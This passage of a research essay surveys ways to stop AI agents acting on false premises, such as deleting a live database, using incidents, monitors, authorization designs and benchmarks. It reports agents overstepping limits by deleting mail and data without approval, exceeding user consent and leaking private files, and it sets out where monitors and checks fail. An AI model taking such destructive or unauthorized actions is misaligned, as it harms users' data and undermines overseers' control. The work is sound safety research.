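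A further experiment on the same tasks varied the direction of the questions and the fixed list separately. With the list, the model scored 81.6% when asked how the action could be wrong and 76.0% when asked what the action required. Without the list, it scored 72.7% and 72.6%. So looking for counterevidence helped only when the model had to commit to its doubts in advance, and the commitment made at least as much difference as the direction of the questions.

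On three of the four models tested, the method completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It also rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined. The benchmark scores only the finished task, so a needless rejection uses extra computation but doesn't lower the score. Needless rejections might matter more to people who had to wait for each redraft.

### When a check is worth making

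BLACKSWAN examines every write. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, look for a rule to decide when an agent should check a remembered fact before acting on it. They study facts remembered from earlier sessions, but the same question applies to a note made at step 3 and used at step 41. In their example, an agent stored a delivery address sixty days ago. It can use the address unchecked to send some printed documents, but it should confirm the address before sending a valuable item. The memory is identical in both cases, so its reliability alone cannot determine whether the agent should check.

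Their first proposition makes this exact. Let $p$ be the probability that the premise is false, $\theta$ the harm if the agent acts on a false premise, and $\kappa$ the cost of declining to act. Without further information, acting costs $\theta p$ on average and declining costs $\kappa$, so the best the agent can do is

$$
V_{\text{stop}} = \min\{\theta p,\ \kappa\}
$$

The agent can also pay $c$ for a check that gives the right answer with probability $r$. The check confirms the premise with probability $\pi = (1-p)r + p(1-r)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the premise is false becomes

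$$
p^{+} = \frac{p(1-r)}{\pi} \quad \text{after a confirmation,} \qquad
p^{-} = \frac{pr}{1-\pi} \quad \text{after a refutation.}
$$

The agent then chooses again between acting and declining, so the total cost of checking first is

$$
V_{\text{ver}} = c + \pi \min\{\theta p^{+}, \kappa\} + (1-\pi)\min\{\theta p^{-}, \kappa\}
$$

A check has value only if some answer would change the agent's decision. If the agent would act whatever the answer, the two minimums average to $\theta p$, and the check only adds $c$ to that.

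Take a premise with a 10% chance of being false, a check that is right 90% of the time, a checking cost of 0.2 and a cost of 5 for declining. The check confirms the premise with probability 0.82. A confirmation lowers the chance of error from 10% to about 1.2%, and a refutation raises it to 50%. Where a refutation would make the agent decline and a confirmation would make it act, checking costs

$$
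V_{\text{ver}} = 0.2 + 0.82 \times 0.0122\,\theta + 0.18 \times 5 = 1.1 + 0.01\,\theta
$$

Acting without a check costs $0.1\theta$. The two are equal when $0.09\theta = 1.1$, which gives a harm of about 12.2. Declining costs 5, and it becomes as good as checking when $1.1 + 0.01\theta = 5$, at a harm of 390. Three examples show the average cost of each choice:

| Harm if the premise is false | Act at once | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
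|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5 | Act |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 | 5 | Check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.2 | 5 | Decline |

In the last row, where the possible harm is greatest, the agent should decline without checking. Even after a confirmation, a 1.2% chance of losing 1,000 costs 12.2 on average, which is more than the cost of declining. The agent would therefore decline whatever the check found, so it should save the 0.2. With a 99% reliable check, the agent should go on checking up to a harm of 4,260, and with a perfect check there is no upper limit as long as the check costs less than 4.5. Because the loss of orders_2 would be very large, the agent needs a highly reliable source rather than a hint from a file name. Without such a source, it should leave the decision to the engineer.

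The calculation depends heavily on $p$, and an agent that has made a mistake is often sure of itself. Suppose the harm from a wrong deletion is 300 and checking counts as a loss of 0.5. If the agent puts the chance of error at 10%, the expected harm from deleting is 30, so it should check. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected harm is 0.3, so it deletes without checking.

Wang and colleagues address this with AMV-GUARD, the system they built around the rule. It estimates the chance of error using a memory's age, its source, any conflicting records and similar features, and adjusts the estimates using past cases. It then finds the most valuable available check, runs it, updates the probabilities and repeats. If no single check is worth running, it considers pairs, because two checks can together change a decision that neither could change alone. The system let harmful actions through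 in 65.8% of cases when it relied on raw confidence scores, and in none when it used the adjusted estimates.

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. An agent first stored facts that it had observed or that the user had told it. In most cases, the experimenters then secretly changed something. The agent then proposed an action from memory. The table compares AMV-GUARD with five alternatives. EnvProbe and CTA are adaptations of earlier methods, and AMV-Static has the same information as AMV-GUARD but doesn't use the result of one check to choose the next.

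| Method | Safe actions allowed | Cases with a harmful action allowed | Average checking cost | Tasks completed | Cases in which an action proceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100% | 66.67% | 0 | 68.23% | 100% |
| Check everything | 100% | 23.67% | 1.976 | 74.58% | 62.67% |
| EnvProbe | 100% | 49.00% | 2.018 | 74.48% | 87.00% |
| CTA | 99.83% | 63.61% | 0.123 | 67.71% | 96.89% |
| AMV-Static | 100% | 0% | 1.843 | 72.34% | 38.83% |
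| AMV-GUARD | 100% | 0% | 1.219 | 73.91% | 44.17% |

AMV-GUARD allowed an action to proceed in only 44.17% of cases because two thirds of the proposed actions were unsafe, as the first row shows. It allowed every safe one, and the rest of the 44.17% were new actions that the agent proposed after learning that a premise was false. Checking everything was less safe because some checks were unreliable, and that method went ahead after a wrong confirmation.

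The perfect safety score excludes cases in which the agent had chosen the wrong action to begin with. When Wang and colleagues counted those too, 7.03% of runs ended in harm. The stored facts had also been true at first and then gone out of date, as Grigorev's premise had. The premise about orders_2 was never true, and a fresh note taken from a genuine configuration file would probably look reliable on features like age and source.

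The result was weaker when the researchers applied the decision rule to AppWorld. The rule reduced the share of cases with a harmful action from 18.95% to 7.89%, but it allowed only 70.5% of the safe actions, and the share of completed tasks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

### Finding the premises

The main objection to this view is that a check can test only premises that have been identified. A query would have shown that orders_2 was live, but something had to prompt the check to run that query.

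StateMirror takes its premises from the text of the command. It missed 390 hallucinated calls, 288 of them because it had not extracted the necessary condition from the code, the command or a file, and only 13 because of the probes themselves. Typical misses involved a requirement hidden in the arguments of a library function or in a command-line option. In the orders_2 case, StateMirror would get little more from the text of the command than the condition that the database exists, which is true. Althoubi's verifier gets its conditions from the shell and the help texts and has the same limitation.

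In AMV-GUARD, a language model proposes premises for the action, and a set of rules adds the ones that each tool always needs. A filter trained on earlier cases then removes irrelevant premises, but it can't add one that both the model and the rules missed. The system found every critical premise on familiar tools, but it missed 4% to 8% of them on unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar kinds of data and loosely worded text. Harmful actions got through in 8% to 15% of cases under these conditions, so missing a few premises can undo much of the protection.

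BLACKSWAN has the best chance of catching the orders_2 mistake. A model that has to list ways a deletion could go wrong may well write "this database may be live", and a read-only query would settle whether it is. But the same model made the original mistake, and its own note, "orders_2 (test)", is in its context when it writes the list. The method does seem to get agents to look in new places. In 53.1% of the tasks that failed under *ACCORD*, the checks had never read anything from the application where the error lay, compared with 11.3% for BLACKSWAN. BLACKSWAN still has trouble with changes that the agent should have made but never proposed, since there is no write to examine. To catch some of these, it also treats the agent's announcement that the task is finished as an action, and checks for anything left undone. Even so, agents using it left 16.1 required changes unmade per 100 tasks.

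Some premises can't be looked up. If the engineer's "old test data" could mean two different databases, no query will show which one the engineer had in mind. Bhatia and Neuman make the same objection to Mastercard and Google's "Verifiable Intent" standard. Oh and colleagues found that BLACKSWAN may raise the same doubt repeatedly when an instruction is ambiguous, and they suggest treating the repetition as a reason to ask the user.

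The methods also differ in what they do when they can't settle a question. Fatmi's boundary refuses any action it can't decide on, and AMV-GUARD declines if the expected loss is too high. StateMirror lets a condition pass if it can't determine whether the condition holds. BLACKSWAN lets a write run if the only remaining doubts are unresolved, and after three redrafts it runs the last version even if a confirmed doubt remains. That is a reasonable way to keep a simulated task moving, but on a live database a deletion could go ahead even after the check had found the danger.

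## The view that the path to an action needs authorization too

Summer Yue's agent had permission to delete mail, and the requirement to wait for her approval existed only as a sentence in its context. If the software controlling access to her mailbox had enforced that requirement, it could have blocked every deletion until it had a record of her approval. Compaction could then have removed the sentence from the agent's context without removing the safeguard. The software would have needed to check for Yue's approval, which she had never given. Checking facts about the mailbox wouldn't have helped, because the agent was right about where the messages were.

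*It's Not Just What Agents Can Do...It's When They Can Do It!* gives a similar rule for an agent that moves records from one system to another: the agent may delete the old records only when `backup_status == "verified"`. The delete command is the same before and after the backup, but running it before the backup can destroy the only copy. The essay concludes that authorization must "constrain the path, not just the destination". *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) likewise treats security as a relation between an action and its context, so the same action can be legitimate in one context and a violation in another.

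### Policies that read the history

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, build the history into the definition of a policy. Their policy $j$ takes the agent $A$, the steps it has completed $P_i$, the action it proposes $s^*$, and a record $\Sigma$ of relevant facts about all the organization's agents. It returns the probability that the action would break the policy:

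$$
\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0, 1]
$$

An ordinary list of allowed tools is a special case that ignores everything except the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if the type is on the list and 1 if it isn't. A policy that uses the history might return 1 for any external email unless $P_i$ contains a person's approval. Another might return a higher number the more sensitive the data the agent has already read. The software then combines the policies into the chance that the action breaks at least one of them:

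$$
v_i = 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1 - \pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)\bigr)
$$

If two policies return 0.5 and 0.2, the combined score is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, and the operator decides which scores block the action or send it to a person. Most policies need only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether anyone has given approval, so the software doesn't have to reread the whole run each time.

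Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework without experiments. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a live agent that went beyond the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, even though each step was permitted. A guard that compared the steps with the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that also considered how the steps combined stopped all the violations.

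They also prove that the history of one run is sometimes not enough to detect a violation. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In two runs the user has the same free hours, but in one a busy hour is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers different slots because of it. Each message looks fine alone, and only a comparison of the runs exposes the leak. Since any single run could have come from an assistant that leaks nothing, a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any leaks of this kind.

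### Beliefs, intentions and permissions

These policies mostly use a record of what the agent did. To catch a false premise, a check also needs a record of what the agent believed and where that belief came from. Shi and colleagues describe such a record in their belief-intention-permission model.

Each belief carries a label $\lambda$ with four parts: the source of the information, its integrity, its age, and the path by which it reached the agent. When the agent plans an action, it submits a structured intention:

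$$
\xi = \langle \alpha, \text{args}, \text{tgt}, \text{just} \rangle
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the action, args its arguments and tgt its target. The last part, just, is a justification that lists the propositions the agent relied on, each with its label. Under this model, the software that runs the agent must label every input on arrival and keep the labels attached while the agent plans. It must also require a justification for every plan and treat missing or unverifiable entries as low trust.

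A trust function then rates each proposition $\varphi$ in the justification:

$$
\text{Trust}(\varphi, \lambda) =
\begin{cases}
\text{High} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{epi}}(\varphi) \ge \theta \text{ and } \tau_{\text{prov}}(\lambda) \in \{\text{attested}, \text{verified}\} \\
\text{Low} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The score $\tau_{\text{epi}}$ measures the strength of the evidence from 0 to 1, with threshold $\theta$. The rating $\tau_{\text{prov}}$ describes the source as attested, verified, unverified or unknown. A well-supported claim from an unknown website therefore gets low trust, and so does a weakly supported claim from a verified file.

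Shi and colleagues use these parts to describe a failure in four stages:

1. **Belief.** The agent receives bad input and forms a false belief, which carries a low-trust label.
2. **Intention.** The belief leads the agent to plan a dangerous action, and the justification cites it.
3. **Permission.** The permission policy allows the action.
4. **Failure.** The action runs and does the damage.

They define the chain for malicious input, but warn that stale or inconsistent configuration files can also mislead an agent. Their defence breaks the chain at the third stage. It blocks a high-risk action if the closest plan before it cites a low-trust belief, and it blocks any action that lacks a verifiable justification. If every cited belief has high trust, a person must still review a high-risk action.

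The proof assumes that every action follows a plan whose justification covers all the beliefs the agent used. It also assumes that the trust function is monotone, meaning that weaker evidence or a worse source can never raise a belief's rating. The check blocks the action if any of these beliefs has low trust, and omitted beliefs count as low trust. Under these assumptions, a high-risk action based on a low-trust belief cannot run. Shi and colleagues stress that this is "not a correctness claim about belief formation".

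They apply the rules on paper to a real incident in which an agent read untrusted public text and then disclosed private files. The agent had permission to read the files and to post in public, so ordinary authorization allowed the disclosure. The new rule would block it because the plan cited the public text. The researchers present the model mainly as a way to organize existing work. The example shows how the rule operates, but not how often a real agent would supply usable justifications.

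### Biba's integrity levels

A close precursor of the rule is Kenneth Biba's integrity model, which MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) set out for the US Air Force. Biba's model keeps unreliable data from corrupting reliable data, whereas earlier military security models kept secrets from people without clearance. Every program and piece of data has an integrity level. In the strict version, a program may read only from its own level or above and write only to its own level or below. In the "low-water mark" version, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of any lower-level data it reads.

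Under the low-water mark policy, an agent that searches the web would soon drop to the bottom level and could no longer change anything important. Shi and colleagues avoid this by attaching levels to individual beliefs. A doubtful web page blocks a deletion only if the agent cites the page as a reason to delete.

MITRE had already recognized that, to prevent indirect corruption, a system must know the origin and path of a piece of information every time a program uses it. In MITRE's integrity model, integrity means that a program keeps to a standard of behaviour, but the model does not assess whether that standard is good. Someone outside the system must first establish that the program works properly. MITRE treats a program that is "malicious or, more likely, incorrect" as an internal threat and leaves it to program verification. This limit matters for honest mistakes because nobody has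 a comparable way to prove in advance that a language model will read a configuration file correctly.

### What the labels would have caught

In the orders_2 case, the agent opens a genuine configuration file at step 3, and the software labels the contents as coming from a verified source. The agent misreads them and concludes that orders_2 is the test copy, but the conclusion keeps the "verified" label. At step 41, the agent cites this belief to justify the deletion. The belief gets high trust because its source is rated "verified" and the evidence looks strong, since the name orders_2 does appear in the test section of the file. The rule against low-trust beliefs therefore doesn't stop the deletion.

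A low evidence score could still stop it. Shi and colleagues define the score's range but not a method for computing it. Scoring the claim properly would require rereading the file and finding that orders_2 is the source of the nightly copy. That would be a check of the facts, and the source label would have supplied only the file's name.

The model also helps with review. The deletion is high-risk, so it goes to the engineer, and the request can now include the agent's reason: "orders_2 is the test copy, according to the configuration file read at step 3". This is much more useful than "Delete old test database" because it gives the engineer a specific claim to check and the file to check it against.

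The result also depends on how the software treats the agent's task notes. If it labels "orders_2 (test)" as the agent's own unverified text, the rule blocks the deletion. But the rule would also block deleting the real test copy whenever the agent relied on a note. If the software loses track of who wrote the note, an agent may later mistake its own guess for a company record.

The model would do better with some of the real incidents. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment. A guess has no source to cite, so an agent that listed it honestly would have failed the check. In Alexey Grigorev's case, the belief that the state file listed only duplicates was true until Claude unpacked the archive and overwrote the file. A system that recorded both the belief and the overwrite could lower its trust in any belief whose source had changed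 since the agent formed it, without needing to understand Terraform.

### Authority that narrows with each delegation

Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, applies to agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Each participant has a scope with four parts: the resources $R$ it may touch, the types of action $A$ it may take, the classes of data $D$ it may handle, and the combinations of actions $X$ it may not perform in one session. When one participant delegates to another, the software works out the new scope from the old one and the limits set for the new participant's role:

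$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{new}} &= R_{\text{old}} \cap R_{\text{role}} \\
A_{\text{new}} &= A_{\text{old}} \cap A_{\text{role}} \\
D_{\text{new}} &= D_{\text{old}} \cap D_{\text{role}} \\
X_{\text{new}} &= X_{\text{old}} \cup X_{\text{role}}
\end{aligned}
$$

As they pass down the chain, permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only grow. Budgets, such as a limit on irreversible effects, also pass down, and each new agent starts with what earlier agents used already deducted. Muruaga proves that an agent further down the chain can never reach more than the agent above it. The software keeps all of this outside the model, so nothing the model writes can reset it.

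The person who starts a session can also declare in advance which actions and resources the task needs. In Muruaga's AgentDojo tests, this reduced successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and successful manipulations, such as changes to a calendar or a scheduled payment, from 90.5% to 12.1%. In another test, on 510 cases where a single permitted action did the harm, 60.4% still got through. The checks are fast, with 99% taking less than about a quarter of a millisecond. The larger drawbacks are the drop in completed tasks and the work of writing the rules. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the rules, the success rate of data theft in the second test rose from zero to 39.9%.

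Four of the destructive actions on AgentDojo succeeded because the rules didn't forbid reading followed by deleting. An operator could forbid that sequence, but an agent that cleans up old databases has to read before it deletes, so the rule would block every correct cleanup along with the deletion of orders_2. Narrowing the scope of permissions has a similar weakness if the agent chooses the scope. The orders_2 agent could delegate the deletion to a second agent with access only to orders_2, and the second agent would have tight permissions for the wrong database.

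### Matching each step to the one before

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from an explicit grant for the session. In its example, a user lets an assistant read her calendar to find free slots, but not read her email or contact anyone. The assistant's general permissions cover all three actions. It reads the calendar, searches her email for background on a meeting, and then sends a message to reschedule the meeting.

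Their software, RAC, checks each proposed step against the grant and against the accepted step it follows from. When a tool returns a result that later steps may use, RAC records a verified "anchor" with a hash (a short fingerprint of the content), the step that produced the result, and the resources the result refers to. A later step can use a resource only if the grant covers it or a verified anchor lists it. The step must also stay within the actions, resources, purpose and conditions that remain from the previous step. The agent's explanation of why a step follows doesn't count as evidence. RAC accepts the calendar search and blocks the email search, so the assistant never reaches the message.

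Zhang and colleagues tested RAC on 1,248 constructed workflows. RAC caught all 1,008 that contained a violation, while the best simpler method, which combined a list of allowed tools with a history of the resources used, missed 509. The researchers derived the correct answers from the same conditions that RAC enforces, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program does what its specification requires. In a second test, which used plans from a language model that hadn't seen the rules, RAC caught 207 of the 223 violations it reached, or 92.8%, against 68.8% for the simpler method. On a real file server, it stopped nine unsafe calls in a set of 29 steps. The checks took less than 0.4 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

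The main practical drawback is that RAC rejects any step that draws on more than one earlier step. It would block a summary that combined two reports, even if the user had authorized both. RAC also accepts the grant without checking it, so a broad grant for all databases whose names begin with "orders" would allow the deletion of orders_2. The hash would show that the agent had read the genuine configuration file, but not that it had understood it.

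A stricter setup might catch the mistake. The grant could name no databases and let the agent delete only those listed in a verified result. An ordinary program, instead of the language model, would read the configuration file and return the list of test copies. The list wouldn't include orders_2, so RAC would refuse the deletion. But the program would have to distinguish the source of the nightly copy from its destination, because both names appear in the test section. A program that collected every name there would repeat the agent's error in an anchor that RAC trusts.

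### Judging an action with the events before it

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, study what they call cumulative authorization failures. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

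Their monitor keeps a graph of where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the new file inherits the recorded origins $\mathcal{L}$ of all of them:

$$
\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)
$$

Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the action's likely effect with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". In tests with two small open models, the agents carried out unsafe actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained planted instructions. When the monitor could block violations and unknowns, these numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks, and a typical check took 24 milliseconds.

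The monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier events when it had the accumulated history, but only 16 when the researchers removed it. The method also needs a fairly complete record. When parts of the record were missing, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%, because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't verify.

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether the history helps people who approve actions by hand. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

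| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

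Reviewers made fewer unsafe approvals when they had more of the history, though they took twice as long. The benefit of arranging the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last prompt led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval was 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When violations depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than engineers who approve routine commands all day. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who encountered only one dangerous command per session, did much worse.

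For orders_2, a prompt of this kind could show the engineer that the agent took the name from the test section of the configuration file and never queried the database. An engineer who knows about the nightly copy might then catch the mistake.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

The tests of Muruaga's design, RAC and Hossain's monitor all concern actions that go beyond what someone authorized. None of them measures how often the design stops an agent that stays within its authority but misreads a genuine source. The designs would probably do poorly on such cases. Provenance, the record of where information came from and how it reached the present step, would show that the agent read the configuration file, wrote a note and proposed the deletion, whether or not orders_2 really was the test copy. A rule that uses only the sources, labels and order of events has to give the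 same answer in both cases. To tell them apart, it would have to use the contents of the file or the state of the database.

Rating beliefs by provenance can also rank a false belief above a true one. If a colleague had warned the agent in an unsigned chat message that orders_2 was live, the warning would rate lower than the agent's misreading of a verified file.

Supporters of the view can reply that a recorded justification still makes the facts easier to check. StateMirror's main weakness was finding the condition to test. If the agent has to state "orders_2 is the test copy" and name its source, the check can test that specific claim by looking for recent orders in the database. It can also reserve slower checks for high-risk actions that rest on old beliefs or on a single file. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) partly applies this idea. Its design lets an action take effect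 only if a complete justification still holds at that moment, including the facts on which the authorization depends. In its tests, a system that checked only the resource went ahead with all twelve production changes whose approval had been revoked.

This reply works only if the justification includes the false premise. Shi and colleagues' proof assumes that the list covers every belief the agent used, but an agent can't list a premise it never noticed. If the PocketOS agent hadn't considered what else was on the storage volume, it could have cited several true beliefs and left out its assumption about the volume's contents. The software could avoid such gaps by treating everything in the context as part of the justification, but then a single unverified web page would block every high-risk action for the rest of the run. Pandey and colleagues describe a similar problem with tracking confidential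 information: a monitor that follows every possible influence rejects nearly all later disclosures, including harmless ones.

A more practical option is to specify some required premises for each dangerous tool. A deletion tool could require a cited source for the claim that no live application uses the target. If an agent had never considered whether one did, it would have no source to cite, and the check would refuse the deletion. The orders_2 agent would cite the configuration file, so the check would still have to look at the database to verify that claim.

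## The view that the error should be stopped in the agent's reasoning

The orders_2 agent could have found its own mistake. In the thirty-seven steps after it misread the configuration file, it measured the size of every database. It had the access and time to run one more query, which would have shown new orders arriving in orders_2.

The basic argument for stopping the error inside the agent is that the agent is in a position to catch it. The agent has read the request and the files, can query the systems, and chooses what to look at next. If agents gathered the right evidence before acting and dropped beliefs that the evidence contradicted, few actions based on false premises would reach a permission check. The checks could go back to controlling who may do what. Correcting an error early also avoids wasted work based on it, and it helps with mistakes that no permission check examines,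 such as a wrong figure in a report.

Several real incidents fit this argument, because Gemini CLI, Claude in Grigorev's case and the PocketOS agent could each have found the mistake with a read-only call. The argument therefore depends on how reliably agents check before they act and how they respond to what they find.

### What counts as evidence for an action

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a benchmark called SAFEACTBENCH to measure this. In one of their examples, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. The refund is right only if C2 is a duplicate, is still eligible for a refund and is for the requested amount. Suppose the agent looks up a different charge, C1, sees $49.99, and refunds $49.99 on C2. The amount may be correct and the refund may go through, but the agent has learned nothing about C2, so a correct result would be luck.

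To detect such cases, the benchmark keeps an "Evidence Ledger", which ties each fact to the tool call that produced it and to the entity it describes. Let $\mathcal{R}(a)$ be the set of facts that an agent must establish before action $a$. Then

$$
\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in \mathcal{R}(a) \text{ is established before } a
$$

A fact about C1 never counts towards a refund of C2, even if the two charges are for the same amount. The rule also covers the results of earlier actions. If the refund returns the identifier R42, a later message to the customer that needs the identifier must use R42, not one from another refund.

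A program compares the agent's tool calls with these requirements, which the agent can't see. Human reviewers examined 300 of the program's judgements and disagreed with five. The program doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it can show what information the agent had obtained but not what the agent relied on.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

SAFEACTBENCH has 656 cases from six fields, including customer service, engineering and healthcare. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent, such as Claude Code or Codex), which makes ten configurations. An agent succeeds on a case only if it meets every requirement.

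| What the agent has to do | Cases | Success rate, worst to best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action: allow, block or defer | 86 | 77.9% to 97.7% |
| Investigate, then correctly take no action | 175 | 34.3% to 72.6% |
| Gather the evidence, then take one correct action | 131 | 31.3% to 61.1% |
| Take several actions in a fixed order | 132 | 12.1% to 65.2% |
| Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 132 | 34.1% to 65.9% |

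Eight of the ten configurations scored above 90% when they only had to judge a proposed action, but none scored above 62% when they had to gather the evidence and take one action themselves.

These groups contain different cases, so the researchers also gave three configurations the same 100 cases in both forms. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the supplied actions correctly, but succeeded on 28% to 52% of the cases when they had to do the work. In another test, both forms supplied the proposed action, but one required the agent to find the evidence itself. The gap was smaller there, between 5 and 13 percentage points for six of the eight configurations with enough data. However, that test scored only the final decision, so an agent could pass without collecting all the evidence it needed.

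Much of the poor performance came from agents acting too early. In the single-action cases, 37% to 67% of agents' first attempts at an action came before they had the required evidence. Once they had that evidence, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine configurations and 83% of the time in the tenth. This suggests that agents mostly need to gather more evidence before acting, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to fix the agent.

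But every single-action case has a correct action to take. An agent that acted too soon broke the benchmark's rule but might have done no harm, so these percentages don't measure how often agents did damage. The cases also can't show how often an agent would mistake evidence against an action for evidence in favour of it, as happened with orders_2.

Making agents more hesitant isn't enough either. The model GLM-5.2 failed about as often in two harnesses, but in different ways. In one, it acted too early in 66% of the single-action cases and almost always took some action. In the other, it acted too early in only 29% but took no action at all in 37%.

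The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and ran three of the configurations again. The agents acted less often, but still did so in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record. It had apparently looked for the record, but the logs don't prove that it noticed the record was missing before it acted.

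A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. The agents became surprisingly cautious when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. They then acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases. They were more careful about an assurance they couldn't confirm than about a missing record. An agent in the orders_2 agent's position lacks a record showing that nobody uses the database, but it gets no such assurance.

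### Correcting a belief partway through a run

An agent that has acted on a false belief might still recover later in the run. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what helps it recover. The paper distinguishes the agent's record, the history it reads, from the world, the actual state of the files and databases. Correcting one does not correct the other.

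Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools for the right value of each square. The researchers collected 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value by two-thirds of the way through a task. They restored the exact state at that point, edited the history in one of several ways, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. Every continuation began with the wrong value still in the grid. They measured "recovery" as the share of the next three squares needing work (or two, if only two were left) that had the right value at the end.

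| History given to the model that continued | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original | 50.1% |
| The original, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The original, plus a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |
| A rewritten version in which the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The truthful note identified the mistaken call, gave the correct value, and explained that the grid still held the wrong one. The rewritten history showed the agent entering the correct value and the tool accepting it. Both included the correct value, so that alone can't explain the results. One plausible explanation is that a model doesn't revisit a square that the history presents as finished. However, 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost after the rewriting came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that loss.

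In a separate set of runs, a note that flagged the error without giving the correct value had no detectable benefit, while a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history. The experiment didn't test refusals, but a permission check's refusal to delete orders_2 would probably help the agent more if it included the fact that the database received orders this morning than if it only returned "denied".

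The experiment also supports self-correction less than the rise from 51% to 66% may suggest. The researchers knew the right answer and wrote it into the note, whereas an agent that has to find its own error gets no such help. Most of the gain, 11.6 of 15.2 points, came from the one square that the note corrected. The note also arrived as a user's message and the rewriting as the agent's own action, and models may give more weight to user messages. So the experiment doesn't separate the effect of truth from the effect of who appears to be speaking.

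The loss from rewriting matters when software shortens an agent's history, as in the compaction that Summer Yue blamed for her deleted email. A summary can safely leave out a mistake if the agent has repaired the damage, but otherwise the omission removes the agent's main reason to go back and repair it.

### Receipts that disagree with the database

After a tool changes data, it normally returns a receipt that reports success or failure. In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the receipt and the data separately. They stopped an agent in AppWorld just after it wrote to a database. They then kept the success receipt or replaced it with one reporting failure, and set the database to its state before or after the write. The same two models continued from there on 65 kinds of task. The table gives the share of runs that completed the whole task.

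| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| The change is present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

A false report of success cost 16.9 points, and a false report of failure cost 10.4. In other words, the value of a success receipt depended on the database by 27.3 points:

$$
(48.9 - 38.5) - (28.5 - 45.4) = 10.4 + 16.9 = 27.3
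$$

An agent that always checked the database itself would do equally well whether the receipt was true or false, but these models clearly relied at least partly on the receipts. In tasks where the write added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Repeating the write would charge a customer twice if the row were a payment.

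The researchers repeated the test with six more models, and the effect was clear in six of the eight models tested. Some of the effect may come from the wording, because the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the application's ordinary confirmation.

In real runs, an accurate receipt can mislead too. Agents declared 1,074 of the original AgentCE-Bench runs finished, and 393 of those still contained a wrong value that a tool had accepted. The receipts correctly showed that the tool had stored the value, but not whether the value was right. A receipt for deleting orders_2 would have the same limitation.

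### Asking the user

When no query can settle what the user meant, the agent has to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to ask. They introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. Most of the gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. The agent can then question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about real gaps.

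The researchers score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. If $P$ is the share of questions that concern a real gap and $R$ is the share of gaps that the agent resolves, then

$$
\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}
$$

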